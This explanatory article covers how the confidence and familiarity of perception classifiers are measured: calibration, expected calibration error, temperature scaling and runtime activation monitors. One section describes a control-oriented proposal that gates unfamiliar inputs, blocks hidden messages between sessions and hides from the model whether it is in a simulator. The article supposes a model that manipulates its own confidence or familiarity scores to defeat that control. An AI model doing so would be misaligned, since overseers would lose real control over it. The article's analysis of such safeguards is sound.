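# How a perception model's confidence and its familiarity with an input are measured

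## What a perception model computes and what can be read from it

A perception model is a trained neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into labels, positions or other estimates of what is in front of the sensor. Cars use such models to find pedestrians, and warehouse robots use them to locate boxes. The models' answers are sometimes wrong, so the engineers who build the surrounding system want to know whether to rely on each one. Two signals can help them judge this. Confidence is a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right. Familiarity is how closely the input resembles the model's training data.

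Other parts of the machine build on these answers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe this in a self-driving car. Learned classifiers interpret signals from the camera and lidar (which measures distance by laser), and higher layers, which people program deliberately, assemble the classified objects into a picture of the road and everyone on it. A separate system uses that picture to choose manoeuvres. Engineers can add a guard that checks each manoeuvre for safety, but if the guard uses the same picture, a misread object makes its checks unreliable too.

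### One frame, from pixels to label

A frame is the complete set of inputs the model receives at one moment. In a car, it might hold a lidar scan, images from six cameras, the objects tracked so far with their velocities, and some internal values saved from the previous frame. A much smaller frame makes the arithmetic easier to follow, so the example here is a single colour crop, 128 pixels high and 64 wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so the frame contains 24,576 numbers. It goes into a classifier with three possible labels (pedestrian, cyclist, background).

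Each layer of the network uses stored weights to compute many weighted sums of the numbers it receives. It then applies a simple fixed function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. After dozens of layers, the 24,576 pixel values have been reduced to a much shorter list of, say, 512 numbers, called the frame's features. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the latent space. Training tends to place crops with similar content near each other in this space, with pedestrians in one region, cyclists in another, and people pushing bicycles somewhere in between. Engineers don't choose what each feature represents, and often nobody can tell after training.

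The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. For each class it stores a vector of weights w and an offset b, and it computes

z = w·h + b

where h is the feature vector and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and have no natural unit. Suppose the crop produces 4.0 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and 0.5 for background. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

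pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the three exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, and dividing each by their total gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The label is the class with the largest value, pedestrian, and that value, 0.90, is the raw confidence, called "raw" because nobody has yet checked it against outcomes. Although the softmax ensures that the three numbers add up to one, nine in ten such answers will not necessarily be right.

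Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, so a crop that scores poorly on all three classes can end up with the same confidence as one that scores well on all three. Doubling every logit raises the example's confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing the label or the order of the classes. The raw confidence therefore depends on the overall scale of the logits, which cannot be determined from the label.

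Anyone with access to the running network can read the label, the softmax values, the logits, the features, and the activations of any earlier layer. Most methods for measuring confidence or familiarity start from one of these quantities.

### How labelled examples set the weights

Before training, the model's weights are random and its labels are useless. To train it, people collect example crops and attach the correct label to each. For every example, the training software computes a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class. If the crop above is labeled as a pedestrian, the loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.11; if it is labeled as a cyclist, the loss is −ln 0.07, about 2.7.

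The software then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope for each logit is the softmax value for that class, minus one if it is the labelled class. For the crop labelled as a cyclist, the slopes are +0.90 for pedestrian, −0.93 for cyclist and +0.03 for background. The step lowers the pedestrian score and raises the cyclist score for feature vectors like this one. The chain rule gives the slopes for the earlier layers, so the step changes the features as well. The software repeats this over small batches of examples, often millions of times.

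Training shapes the raw confidence directly because the loss is calculated from the softmax values. It does not shape familiarity in the same way, since the standard loss has no term for inputs unlike the training examples and training does not correct the weights for how the network handles such inputs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers build the weights experimentally from examples and hope that a system that works on those examples will work on all similar ones.

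Once training ends, engineers normally freeze the weights. The deployed classifier is then a fixed function that gives the same numbers for the same frame each time, apart from small variations in current software that engineers could remove by making it run more slowly. An error rate measured in March therefore still describes the same function in June, though the streets it is used on may have changed. Some systems keep adjusting their weights in use, so engineers have to repeat the measurements for them.

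### Two questions about the same answer

Whether a model's answer is likely to be right and whether the input resembles the training data are separate questions. Models tend to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, but an answer can be likely to be right on an unfamiliar input or likely to be wrong on a familiar one.

If the training set holds thousands of crops of pedestrians at dusk, blurred by the car's motion, then another such crop is familiar by any sensible measure. But the blur removes the details that distinguish a person walking from a person on a bicycle. The logits might be 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, which the softmax turns into 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. A raw confidence of 0.45 is reasonable for such an ambiguous image, and a bigger training set might not raise it much, because the pixels don't contain those details.

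Suppose a closed patio umbrella stands at the kerb, tall, narrow and draped in dark cloth, and no umbrella of this kind appeared in training. Its features may still fall far on the pedestrian side of the latent space, with logits of 6, 1 and 0. The model then wrongly labels it a pedestrian, with a raw confidence of 0.99. The background class offers little protection, because the network learned that class from examples too, and none of them showed an umbrella like this one. The softmax divides a total of one among the three classes, leaving nothing for "none of the above".

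If a perception model mistakes an umbrella for a pedestrian, the car stops needlessly. Mistaking a pedestrian for an umbrella is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. If the object is something harder, a high softmax value for "cardboard box" doesn't make driving over it any safer. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that a label is wrong, either. A pedestrian in a mascot costume may be unlike anything in the training set and still receive the right label.

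In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) describe high raw confidence on a strange input as a common failure, so they looked for a signal outside the softmax. They ran the training images of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through an embedding model (a network used only for its features) and stored the resulting vectors. Their method accepts a new image if at least N of the stored vectors lie within a distance L of its own vector, and otherwise sets the classifier's prediction aside as uncertain. The classifier needs no retraining and can be a different network from the one that supplies the features.

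Kazanskii and Kasianov call the accepted predictions "confident", but they measure familiarity, and the literature uses the two words interchangeably. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of latent space. They scored each pairing of classifier and embedding model by how far accuracy rose as the method rejected more images, on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 the best gain possible. For the same classifier, ResNet-50, the best score during tuning was 0.49 with a large embedding model, DINO-V2, and 0.21 with a small one, MobileNet-V2. The preferred N was 24 with DINO-V2 and 1 with MobileNet-V2. Familiarity is therefore always measured relative to a set of features that people choose, and people also tune the thresholds.

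### A proposal that puts both signals to work

One informal engineering proposal builds a system around these two signals. It began as an addition to Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's 2019 picture of advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services rather than a single general agent. The system's central component is a gate that checks whether each frame belongs to the training distribution before passing it to the model. The gate could use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and that rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. If a frame fails the check, the gate withholds it from the model and a simpler, trusted controller takes over. Low confidence or a fault in the main system can trigger a similar handover. Code that people have written and carefully validated makes these decisions, and the model cannot overrule it.

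The other parts of the proposal are there to make the measurements hold:

- The system splits work into the smallest possible tasks and clears the model's input memory after each one.
- Inputs and outputs carry only what the task requires, in a form people can read, which leaves little room for one session to pass a hidden message to the next.
- Models with different origins check each other's work.
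- Training happens only in a simulator. When the real world produces a surprise, the system logs the frame, the expected outcome and what actually happened, and a generative model turns the record into many variants for practice.

A model that receives only frames resembling the simulator's, with no other context, should be unable to distinguish the simulator from the road. Its measured behaviour in simulation should then carry over to the road. The proposal's strong conclusion is that engineers can therefore bound the probability of failure and prove the model safe enough for its task.

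Gerald Monroe argues for a similar arrangement in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He describes an "In distribution detector" that compares the current task and input with the training set. This in effect turns a general system into a narrow one, he says, and the builder's tolerances determine how narrow. He argues that nobody has to know that a particular output is good, as long as the model has been benchmarked and its failure rate on training inputs is known. He acknowledges that stopping on unfamiliar input doesn't work for a surgical robot in mid-operation, which has to carry on as best it can. He would limit the harm physically, with interlocks and a tether, so that the robot could kill no one but the patient.

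"Prove" is too strong a word. Bloomfield and Rushby describe what they call the dependability perspective, the engineering tradition behind critical systems. On that view, no one can give strong assurance for a learned component, because its workings are opaque and testing reaches only a fraction of the possible inputs in any feasible time. The proposal addresses this by shrinking the set of inputs until testing does cover it. But the gate that restricts the inputs usually contains a learned component too, such as the autoencoder, so the human-written code that holds the authority relies on a number from another network. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar difficulty with a learned selector that switches between emergency systems according to road conditions. They think the selector's job may be simple enough for a weaker standard of assurance, but it is much less clear whether recognising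 unfamiliar frames is equally simple.

Some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose engineers have found from a benchmark that the model fails on one familiar frame in 100,000. Suppose also that one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that the gate lets through a fifth of those, and that the model fails on half of what gets through. Unfamiliar frames then cause a failure in one frame in 10,000, about ten times as many failures as familiar frames cause. The benchmark provides no information about the other three figures, so the engineers have to measure them separately.

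The design also assumes that confidence and familiarity are empirical quantities, which people establish from outside by comparing the model with data, and that the model does not set them itself. If the model could set its own confidence or make an unfamiliar input appear familiar, the outer code would have only nominal control. The assumption is plausible for a frozen pedestrian classifier, which has no way to indicate its own reliability beyond the numbers its weights produce. Still, the raw confidence is one of those numbers, and many familiarity scores use features from the same network whose reliability is in doubt. How far either signal counts as measured from outside depends on how people process it after it leaves the network and which data they use.

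## What training records and what needs withheld data

Engineers sometimes say that a model's confidence and familiarity scores are obtained "during training", a phrase that can cover four stages. First, the training software adjusts the weights on labelled examples. Engineers then freeze the weights and may run the training examples through the network again to store a description of the resulting features. Third, they use withheld data, which are labelled examples that played no part in adjusting the weights, to measure how often the answers are right at each level of raw confidence and to set the thresholds for accepting an answer. Finally, they measure the finished system on a test set that nobody has used for any earlier decision.

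Strictly speaking, training only adjusts the model's weights. The trained model produces a raw confidence for any frame, but training doesn't show how often that confidence is justified. The extra pass over the training examples provides the reference data that a familiarity score compares new frames with. To measure how often either signal leads to a wrong decision, engineers need data that was not used in any earlier stage.

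### Confidence on the training examples

The training software computes softmax values for every example it processes, so logging raw confidence beside the correct labels would take almost no extra work. But the log would be a poor guide to the model's reliability, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. One frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship", so the labels could not help a model classify new pictures. They then trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with the same settings as for the real labels.

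The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels under the same conditions, it again reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy therefore could not be used to tell the useful classifier from the useless one.

Raw confidence on the training images has the same defect. Driving the loss towards zero pushes the softmax value of each example's label towards 1. Checking the random-label network against its own training labels would show confidence near 1 and no errors, but the network was right on about one in ten new photographs.

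Real datasets usually have only a few wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90%. In other experiments, a larger Inception network matched only 95.20% of about a million random ImageNet labels from 1,000 classes, and the older AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when the training penalised large weights.

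*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the statistical reasoning. If networks could represent only simple rules, random labels would produce a high training error, because no simple rule fits them. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they can fit even random labels with low training error. Training figures are more informative when a network sees each example only once. The software then computes the network's answer before adjusting any weight on that example, so the example is equivalent to withheld data at that point.

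### Records of the training process

Some researchers keep a log over the whole course of training and use it to study the dataset. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the softmax value of the correct label for each training example after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training set. If pₑ is that value after epoch e, and there are E epochs, they computed

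mean = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

spread = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − mean)²]

A crop with values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has a mean of 0.95 and a spread of 0.03, which marks it as easy to learn. Values of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.55 and a spread of 0.30. Swayamdipta and colleagues call such examples ambiguous. A low mean with a low spread marks an example as hard to learn. They call the mean "confidence", but unlike raw confidence, it is based on the probability the model gives the correct label, even when the model ranks another label higher.

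They mapped four text datasets in this way and found that most examples were easy. Many of the hard ones were mislabelled. To find more of these errors, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 sentence puzzles, and trained a small classifier to recognise the flipped examples from their mean confidence. They then applied it to the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. In that sample, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones.

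The ambiguous examples were useful for training. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separately collected test set, while a model trained on everything scored 86.0%. On WinoGrande's own validation examples, the first model scored slightly lower than the second, 78.7% against 79.7%.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, kept a simpler record, counting a forgetting event whenever the network misclassified a training example that it had classified correctly the last time it came up. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network learned 91.7% of the examples and never forgot them in any of five training runs. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 31.3%. When they randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, the network forgot every one of them at least once, and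 they were among the images it forgot most often. A new network trained without the 30% of CIFAR-10 that had the fewest forgetting events reached about the same test accuracy.

These records describe training examples, and computing them requires the correct label and repeated measurements while the weights change. A new frame from a car's camera has neither. Swayamdipta and colleagues had to train on a development set as well to compare their means with the agreement among human annotators on it, so that set was no longer withheld. Engineers could save copies of the network from several epochs and measure how much their answers to a new frame differ, which needs no label. But this would be a new score, and they would still need withheld data to learn how well it predicts errors. If a log shows that blurred crops at dusk were hard to learn, engineers can use it to decide where to collect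 more examples, but they can't use it to determine the error rate on new blurred crops.

### Stored features and activation patterns

With the weights frozen, engineers can run the training set through the network again and summarise the features. *TrustMix* (2026) describes computing their mean and covariance (how much each feature varies, and how pairs of features vary together) in a single pass. The summary's size depends on the number of features. The pedestrian classifier has 512, so its summary holds 512 means and a 512-by-512 covariance table, whether it comes from ten thousand crops or ten million.

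The same weights can give good or poor statistics, depending on how many examples the statistics are computed from. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) showed this in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using a language model that sorts users' requests by intent. They trained it on five examples per intent, then computed the feature covariance from either 60 examples or about 30,000. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar requests, the score wrongly accepted about 75% of unfamiliar requests with the smaller sample and 5% with the larger one. Sixty examples are too few to show how the model's 768 features vary together. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which fits the finding in *TrustMix* that 1% of ImageNet's training set, still more than 12,000 images, was enough.

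Another option is to store which neurons were active. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, ran the training images through a finished classifier again. For each correctly classified image, they recorded which neurons in a layer close to the output had positive values, and they stored these patterns separately for each class. In operation, their monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern matches none of those stored for the predicted class. They could also loosen the monitor to accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons.

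The experiments tested monitors for handwritten digits and for traffic signs, where monitoring covered only the stop-sign class. The classifiers misclassified 1.19% of the digit images and 3.27% of the traffic-sign images in the validation sets, which were withheld from training.

| Differences allowed | Digits: images flagged | Digits: flagged images misclassified | Signs: images flagged | Signs: flagged images misclassified |
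|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A monitor that requires an exact match can never flag a correctly classified training image, because that image's pattern is already in the store. The traffic-sign classifier got 99.98% of its training images right, so the monitor would have flagged at most 0.02% of them. It flagged nearly a third of the validation images. Cheng and colleagues therefore used validation images to decide how far to loosen the matching requirement.

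Loosening the match makes the monitor catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes. The exact-match monitor flagged about 69% of them, while the version that allowed two differences flagged about 16%. These figures come from multiplying the table's two columns for digits and dividing by the error rate. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine in the sense that the pattern is absent from the store.

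Later monitors store other summaries. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, describes one that sets the cut-off between 0 and 1 at a percentile of the observed values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes storing only each neuron's lowest and highest values across the training set. Some new frames will fall outside these ranges by chance. With 10,000 training values per neuron, a new value from the same distribution has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of being a new extreme. Across 512 neurons, this can put up to about one frame in ten outside the ranges.

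### Why training features cluster too tightly

If training continues long enough, it also moves the features of training examples in the same class towards their average, an effect called neural collapse. The trend appears well before the collapse is complete, according to *MahaVar* (2026).

The features of new examples do not collapse to the same degree. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained networks on five image datasets past the point where they made no training errors. They measured how widely the features spread within each class, relative to the distance between classes. In every case the test images stayed much more spread out than the training images, although the training features did not always collapse fully either. The gap narrowed as they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to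 50,000 images, because the test features became less spread out and the training features more so.

Suppose engineers choose a distance threshold that accepts 95% of the training crops. Those crops form an unusually tight cluster, so new crops from the same streets will tend to lie further out, and the gate will reject more than the intended 5% of them. In the proposal with the trusted backup controller, each of these rejections would cause a needless handover.

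Reusing examples can cause the same problem even if they weren't used to train the weights. The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector with a stored mean and covariance, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Across the n examples used to compute those statistics, the average squared distance always equals the number of features, d. For new examples from the same bell-shaped distribution, it is about d × n/(n − d). With 512 features and 1,000 reference crops, the average is 512 for the reference crops and roughly 1,050 for new ones. With 100,000 reference crops, the two averages differ by less than 1%.

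*SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe the consequences can be, using a frozen classifier that detects coughs in audio. The researchers split a collection of recordings in half and used the correctly detected coughs in one half as the reference for the distance. They then chose the best threshold, 39.5, on that same half. Correctly detected coughs there had an average distance of 30.8, but those in the other half averaged 44.7, and the share of all coughs that the system detected fell from 71.1% to 21.3%. False alarms in the other half were even further away, at 63.4 on average, so the distance was still useful. The paper concludes that thresholds do not transfer even between parts of one dataset. The experiment is better evidence against using the same recordings for both the reference and the threshold, a problem that a separate batch for the threshold would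 have removed.

### Setting thresholds and testing them

The basic way to measure raw confidence against withheld data is to count how often the classifier is right at a given confidence level. If 2,000 withheld crops have a raw confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, and the classifier is right on 1,640 of them, its accuracy at that level is 82%, which is lower than its raw confidence. Engineers can use the same data to fit a correction such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, or to set a cut-off by conformal prediction, which limits how often the correct answer is left out.

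Once engineers have used withheld data to choose a setting, the results for that setting on the same data become too favourable. If 20 candidate settings all have a true error rate of 2%, each should produce about ten errors on 500 withheld frames, but some will produce fewer by chance. If their errors fall independently, the best of the 20 will typically produce about five, an apparent error rate of 1%. A fresh test set would bring the estimate back to around 2%, provided the engineers do not keep adjusting the system until the test result improves.

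Kazanskii and Kasianov kept these stages separate when they tested their neighbour-counting method. They chose the required number of neighbours on three quarters of ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet, and tested on the remaining quarter. They also tested on ObjectNet, whose photographs differ more from the training data. For one classifier, DeiT-Base, the score was 0.480 in tuning, 0.449 on the remaining quarter and 0.214 on ObjectNet. The drop from tuning to the remaining quarter is within the variation between groups of test images. The drop to ObjectNet is much larger, though results there also varied widely. It suggests that results on familiar photographs reveal little about performance on less familiar ones.

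### How much a clean test can show

Even an untouched test set has limited power, which depends on its size. If a model has an error rate p, the chance that it gets 1,000 independent frames right in a row is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model makes no errors on 1,000 test frames, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, an error-free run would happen less than one time in twenty. For n error-free frames, the bound is approximately 3/n. One error in the 1,000 raises the bound to about 0.47%. To support the failure rate of one in 100,000 used in the earlier example, engineers would need about 300,000 independent frames without an error. To bound the error rate of high-confidence answers, they must count only test frames that received high confidence.

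Video frames are far from independent, so video is a slower way to reach such numbers than it seems. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 consecutive frames last 33 seconds and may show one person crossing one road. The frozen network receives almost the same pixels each time and usually gives the same answer, so the other 999 frames may add little to the first.

A standard approximation from survey statistics shows how much is lost. When n frames come in clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a clip, the frames are worth about

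n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 1,000 error-free frames in ten clips of 100, the results are:

| Correlation within a clip, ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Engineers cannot estimate ρ from a test without errors, because there are no errors to compare. They have to estimate it from other tests in which the model failed, or cautiously count each clip as a single trial. Even that may overstate the number of independent trials if all ten clips come from the same street on the same evening. A simulator can generate thousands of separately drawn scenes, which solves the counting problem, but the bound then applies only to the simulator's scenes.

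Similar frames can also undermine the split between training and withheld data. If software assigns the frames of a video at random, most withheld frames will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The confidence and familiarity measured on them will then be misleadingly high. Engineers avoid this by assigning whole drives to one set or the other, or whole locations if they want to test the model on streets absent from its training data.

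## Confidence as a measured frequency of being right

A raw confidence of 0.90 becomes useful once someone has counted how often answers with that confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the standard definition. Draw an input at random, and let Y be its correct label, Ŷ the model's label and P̂ the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

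P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Among all answers with a confidence of 0.8, then, 80% should be right. The same test applies to a confidence value that a model has been trained to output as an answer. The probability on the left depends on the distribution of inputs, so the definition has meaning only once that distribution is specified.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that gives every crop a confidence of 0.60 and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though 40% of its answers are wrong and its confidence can't be used to tell which.

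Calibration also differs from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose another classifier labels 100 crops, with a confidence of 0.99 on the 80 it gets right and 0.98 on the 20 it gets wrong. A cut-off at 0.985 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but the classifier is badly calibrated because its answers at 0.98 are always wrong. An engineer who only needs a cut-off can use these scores as they are, but one who multiplies the probability of a pedestrian by the severity of a collision needs the probability itself to be accurate.

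### Why training should produce calibrated probabilities

The loss used in training gives some reason to expect good calibration. Take a large group of crops that all have the same features, and suppose that a share q of them show pedestrians and the rest cyclists. The network has to give them all the same probability of "pedestrian", p. Its average loss on the group is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

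and the slope of this curve is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The slope is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q, so the average loss is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one. If q is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. With more than two classes, the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), which is zero only when every reported probability matches the true one.

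Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probabilities and the outcome. For two classes its expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², with slope 2(p − q), so it too is lowest at p = q. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that the log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to how well a model predicts rare events.

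### Why a trained network can still be overconfident

The argument above relies on a large group of crops with the same features. In a real training set, each crop usually appears with a single label, and a network with enough weights can tell it apart from all the others. For each such crop, q is effectively 1, and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. Once the network labels every training crop correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the loss on every crop.

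The same change can raise the loss on withheld data. Take crops with the logits from the first example, 4.0 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and 0.5 for background. Doubling these logits lowers the loss by about 0.10 for each crop that shows a pedestrian and raises it by about 2.4 for each crop that shows a cyclist. If the crops show only pedestrians and cyclists, doubling lowers the average loss only when fewer than about 4% show cyclists. A network that has memorised its training labels doesn't mistake cyclists for pedestrians in the training set, so training continues to push the logits up.

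Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the log loss got worse because the network was getting worse at estimating probabilities. In other experiments, deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the poor calibration.

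### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the comparison of confidence with accuracy on withheld data to a single figure. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Here is the calculation for 1,000 detections:

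| Confidence | Detections | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 0.76 | | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.09. It doesn't show the direction of each gap, so engineers have to look at the bins to see that this model is overconfident. They may also want to know the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here, if a single badly calibrated range of confidence could be dangerous.

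The ECE depends on how the detections are binned. Suppose the model had been right on 255 of the 300 detections at 0.75, an accuracy of 0.85. It would then be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.75, and the ECE would still be 0.09. But if one wide bin held both groups, the two errors would partly cancel. The bin's average confidence would be 0.883 and its accuracy 0.85, so the ECE would fall to 0.03.

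Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance can create a gap when each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8, and engineers divide them into 100 bins of ten, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10. This is larger than the overconfident model's gap in the table. With ten bins of 100, the average gap is about 0.03.

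Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this bias is smaller for more accurate models and can change a study's conclusion. When they compared image classifiers from one family, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE than the less accurate ones.

Researchers also disagree about where to put the bin edges. A well-trained classifier gives most of its answers high confidence, so if the bins have equal width, the lower ones are nearly empty. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal counts. Because papers choose different bins, small differences between their ECE figures may not mean much.

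ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies would score perfectly. They therefore report ECE alongside the Brier score, which avoids this problem because it also measures how well the predictions separate one input from another.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a badly calibrated classifier divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

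pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.94 at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top probability to 0.74 but leaves the label unchanged. Engineers freeze the network and choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on withheld data. Finding T takes a fraction of a second on most hardware.

A single temperature can correct several bins at once. If the 1,000 detections above came from a model with only two classes, a temperature of 1.7 would lower confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.85, 0.66 and 0.53. The ECE would drop from 0.09 to about 0.004, though engineers would need fresh data to confirm the improvement.

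However, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs gets the more confident answer. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.91, and logits of 2.2, 0 and −10 give 0.90. At T = 2, the first falls to 0.69 and the second to 0.75, so their order reverses. A team that uses a confidence cut-off must therefore choose it again after changing the temperature.

Guo and colleagues tested this method on then state-of-the-art networks, most of which had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 before any correction. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100, and that of a 152-layer network from 0.055 to 0.019 on ImageNet. They also tried a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a full table of weights. With 100 classes, the table has 10,000 entries, far too many to fit to 5,000 withheld images, and this correction raised the ECE of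 the 110-layer network to 0.255.

### Newer image classifiers

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks were becoming less well calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues checked this on 180 models from 16 families and found no general trend of this kind. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, including the Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with an architecture first designed for language.

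Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in three newer, accurate image classifiers. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.77. A car with such a model would hand over control more often than necessary. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

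The two studies differ on why some models are better calibrated than others. Minderer and colleagues point to architecture. When they pretrained the same network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Hekler and colleagues think training matters more, at least for how calibration changes on altered images. On corrupted ImageNet images, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption got worse. After ConvNeXt and BEiT were retrained on photographs of skin lesions, their calibration got worse with corruption, which is the usual pattern. But the models Hekler and colleagues compared differ in architecture, pretraining and other settings, and they acknowledge that they did not separate these causes. Minderer and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining, so their result does not rule out an effect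 of the kind of pretraining.

A more accurate model can be a better choice than a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two such models from the same family, in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty at every rate of declining up to 70%. That may not hold where some mistakes do far more harm than others, as they do on a road.

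### Object detectors

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but an object detector also has to draw a box around each object. Researchers usually count a box as right if its class is correct and it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection with an overlap of 0.6 is right if the required minimum is 0.5 and wrong if it is 0.75. The same detector therefore has a different calibration error for each minimum, even on the same images.

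Small objects make this worse. If a box 100 pixels square is four pixels too far to the left, its overlap with the true box is 0.92. For a box ten pixels square, the same shift gives 0.43, which is below a minimum of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that the overlap measure fails at this scale, and trains its detector using a different measure of correctness.

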